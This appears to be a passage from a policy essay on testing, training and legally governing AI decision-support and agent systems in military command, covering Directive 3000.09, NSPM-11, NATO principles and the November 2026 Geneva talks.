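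CSET recommends that units using decision-support systems be certified regularly, with tests of the people as well as the software. Retests now usually follow a declared software change, such as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude in Maven. Drawing on aviation and nuclear power, Richard and colleagues would add expiry dates for evidence and retests whenever behaviour changes. They would also reopen the assessment whenever someone adds an agent to a group, even if the new agent has passed its own tests. For small changes, they point to US medical regulation, which lets manufacturers get a limited range of modifications approved in advance.

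A retest needs enough tasks to distinguish a real change in performance from luck. Suppose an agent completes 40 out of 50 tasks in March and 36 out of 50 in June. The drop may be luck, because two identical agents would differ by four or more tasks in over a third of such comparisons. If the scores were 400 and 360 out of 500, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. A small unit is unlikely to have the time or test cases for 500 runs, so it makes sense for a central team to run them and for the unit to check local conditions.

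### Training people on wrong outputs

CSET wants thorough training in what a system can and cannot do, with examinations for anyone who uses it in lethal operations. Trainers could also include deliberately wrong outputs in exercises, so that officers learn what a mistake looks like. A non-military experiment reported by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008 provides some evidence for this. In it, 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced the adviser's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although the training did not fully remove the problem. The West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but that study can't show that training was the reason.

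Trainers have to decide how many wrong outputs to include in an exercise. If a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, an officer in a realistic exercise would see an average of one error in 50 outputs, which is too few to learn much from. If half the outputs are wrong, officers may learn to reject good advice. It is probably best to include more errors than occur in real service, tell the officers so, and score them on both the wrong advice they accept and the right advice they reject.

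The errors in an exercise should also resemble real ones. For example, an exercise could show a school marked as a military site by a label that is ten years old, which would teach officers to ask how old a label is. They learn very little from an implausible error, such as a tank battalion in the middle of the sea.

### Recording rejections and incidents

Richard and colleagues would record the reasons for rejected advice, and CSET wants units to document software flaws and user mistakes. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer who keeps these records, shares new information and reports incidents to a higher authority. The armed services already report accidents in much the same way, so the routine would be familiar. However, accidents are easier to notice than a bad recommendation that an officer approved. Reporting to a higher authority matters because a commander may not welcome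 a record of the unit's mistakes.

Much of the experience with these measures comes from other fields:

| Measure | Where people have used or tested it | What remains a proposal for command systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on place and task | Self-driving cars; Army Cyber Command's agents | Limits that a commander sets for each operation |
| Monitoring in service | Data monitoring in health care, finance and industry | Monitoring agents' behaviour; comparison with a frozen copy |
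| Retesting after change | Declared software changes | Expiry dates; retests when behaviour changes |
| Wrong outputs in training | A small laboratory experiment | Exercises with planted errors; examinations for operators |
| Recorded rejections | Accident reports in the armed services | Logs of rejected advice; a responsible AI officer in each unit |

### What the US directive covers

Armed forces can adopt all of these measures voluntarily. The main US rule requiring anything similar is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Autonomous weapons outside exempt categories need senior review before development and again before fielding, although officials can waive the reviews for urgent military need.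 Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 text added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

The key phrase has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That is a fair reason for some flexibility, but the vagueness makes it hard to prove that anyone has broken the rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

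Another unclear term is the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security gives the example of a brigade sending a drone swarm against a particular tank formation. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, or whether the operator's choice covered only the formation.

The directive does not cover most decision support systems, because it applies only to weapon systems. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, which an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) said were subject to other policies. Suppose software ranks 1,000 buildings as targets, an officer approves one, and an ordinary guided missile hits it. The directive governs the missile, but the ranking probably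 did more to determine who died. The ranking software does not have to go through the directive's two reviews, although other Pentagon policies may apply to it and the law of war still requires the attacker to verify the target.

Just Security considers it unclear where agents that propose courses of action would fall. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software leading to a strike is itself a weapon system and should be regulated as one. This would close the gap, but the regulation would need to define carefully which software it covers. Staff also use Maven for budgets and supplies, and putting a spare-parts forecast through a weapons review would waste time.

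The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. That policy could cover decision support even if the directive doesn't. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though that approval alone does not make them law.

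### International rules

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is much broader and applies to military AI in general, including decision support. It asks states to test systems throughout their life cycles, to monitor those that keep learning, and to train users in ways that reduce automation bias. Researchers recommend similar measures. But the declaration is not legally binding, and each state judges its own compliance.

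NATO's policy is similarly broad. In 2021 the alliance adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, and in 2024 it revised its AI strategy. The principles require, among other things, that people can trace how a system reached its output and can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They don't specify how much time an officer needs to review a target, or how often a headquarters must retest an agent.

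Negotiators came closest to binding international rules in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed to finish negotiations within a year. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Russia objected. On 21 November, the conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that US opposition also helped weaken the text. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*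 (2026).

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out most decision support, because a person formally selects the target. As the rules stand, those that cover decision support are voluntary, while the directive that binds the Pentagon mostly excludes it:

| Text | Binding? | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | Yes, within the Pentagon | No, unless it counts as part of a weapon system |
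| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes |
| NATO principles (2021) | No, a political commitment | Yes, in general terms |
| UN mandate (November 2026) | Undecided | Probably not |

### Would binding rules slow useful tools?

Supporters of binding rules can point to how easily a government can change its own policy. A week after the June memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would protect troops and allies if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment over force. A treaty or a law would be harder to rewrite in 90 days. Binding rules would also help a military that wants to test properly but fears falling behind a rival that doesn't, provided the rival accepts them too.

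The argument for fast adoption is that useful tools save lives only once people have them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption as compatible with systems that are robust, steerable and controllable. A program that compares targets with public maps and flags schools would do no good during a year-long approval process. Delays can also keep faulty tools in use. If a supplier fixes an error in two days but certification takes 90, officers will either work with the known error for three months or stop using the tool.

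Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can examine a drone, but they would struggle to tell whether an officer in a foreign headquarters studied a target for twenty minutes or twenty seconds. States would have to show each other classified logs, and few are likely to agree to that.

These objections are strongest against rules that require approval before every software change, and much weaker against national laws that require a military to keep logs, check a sample of approved targets and show the results to legislators. These laws would add little delay before a strike, and much of the work could be done afterwards. Rules on software changes could let an urgent fix go into service at once, under an approval that expires after 30 days unless testers confirm the fix.
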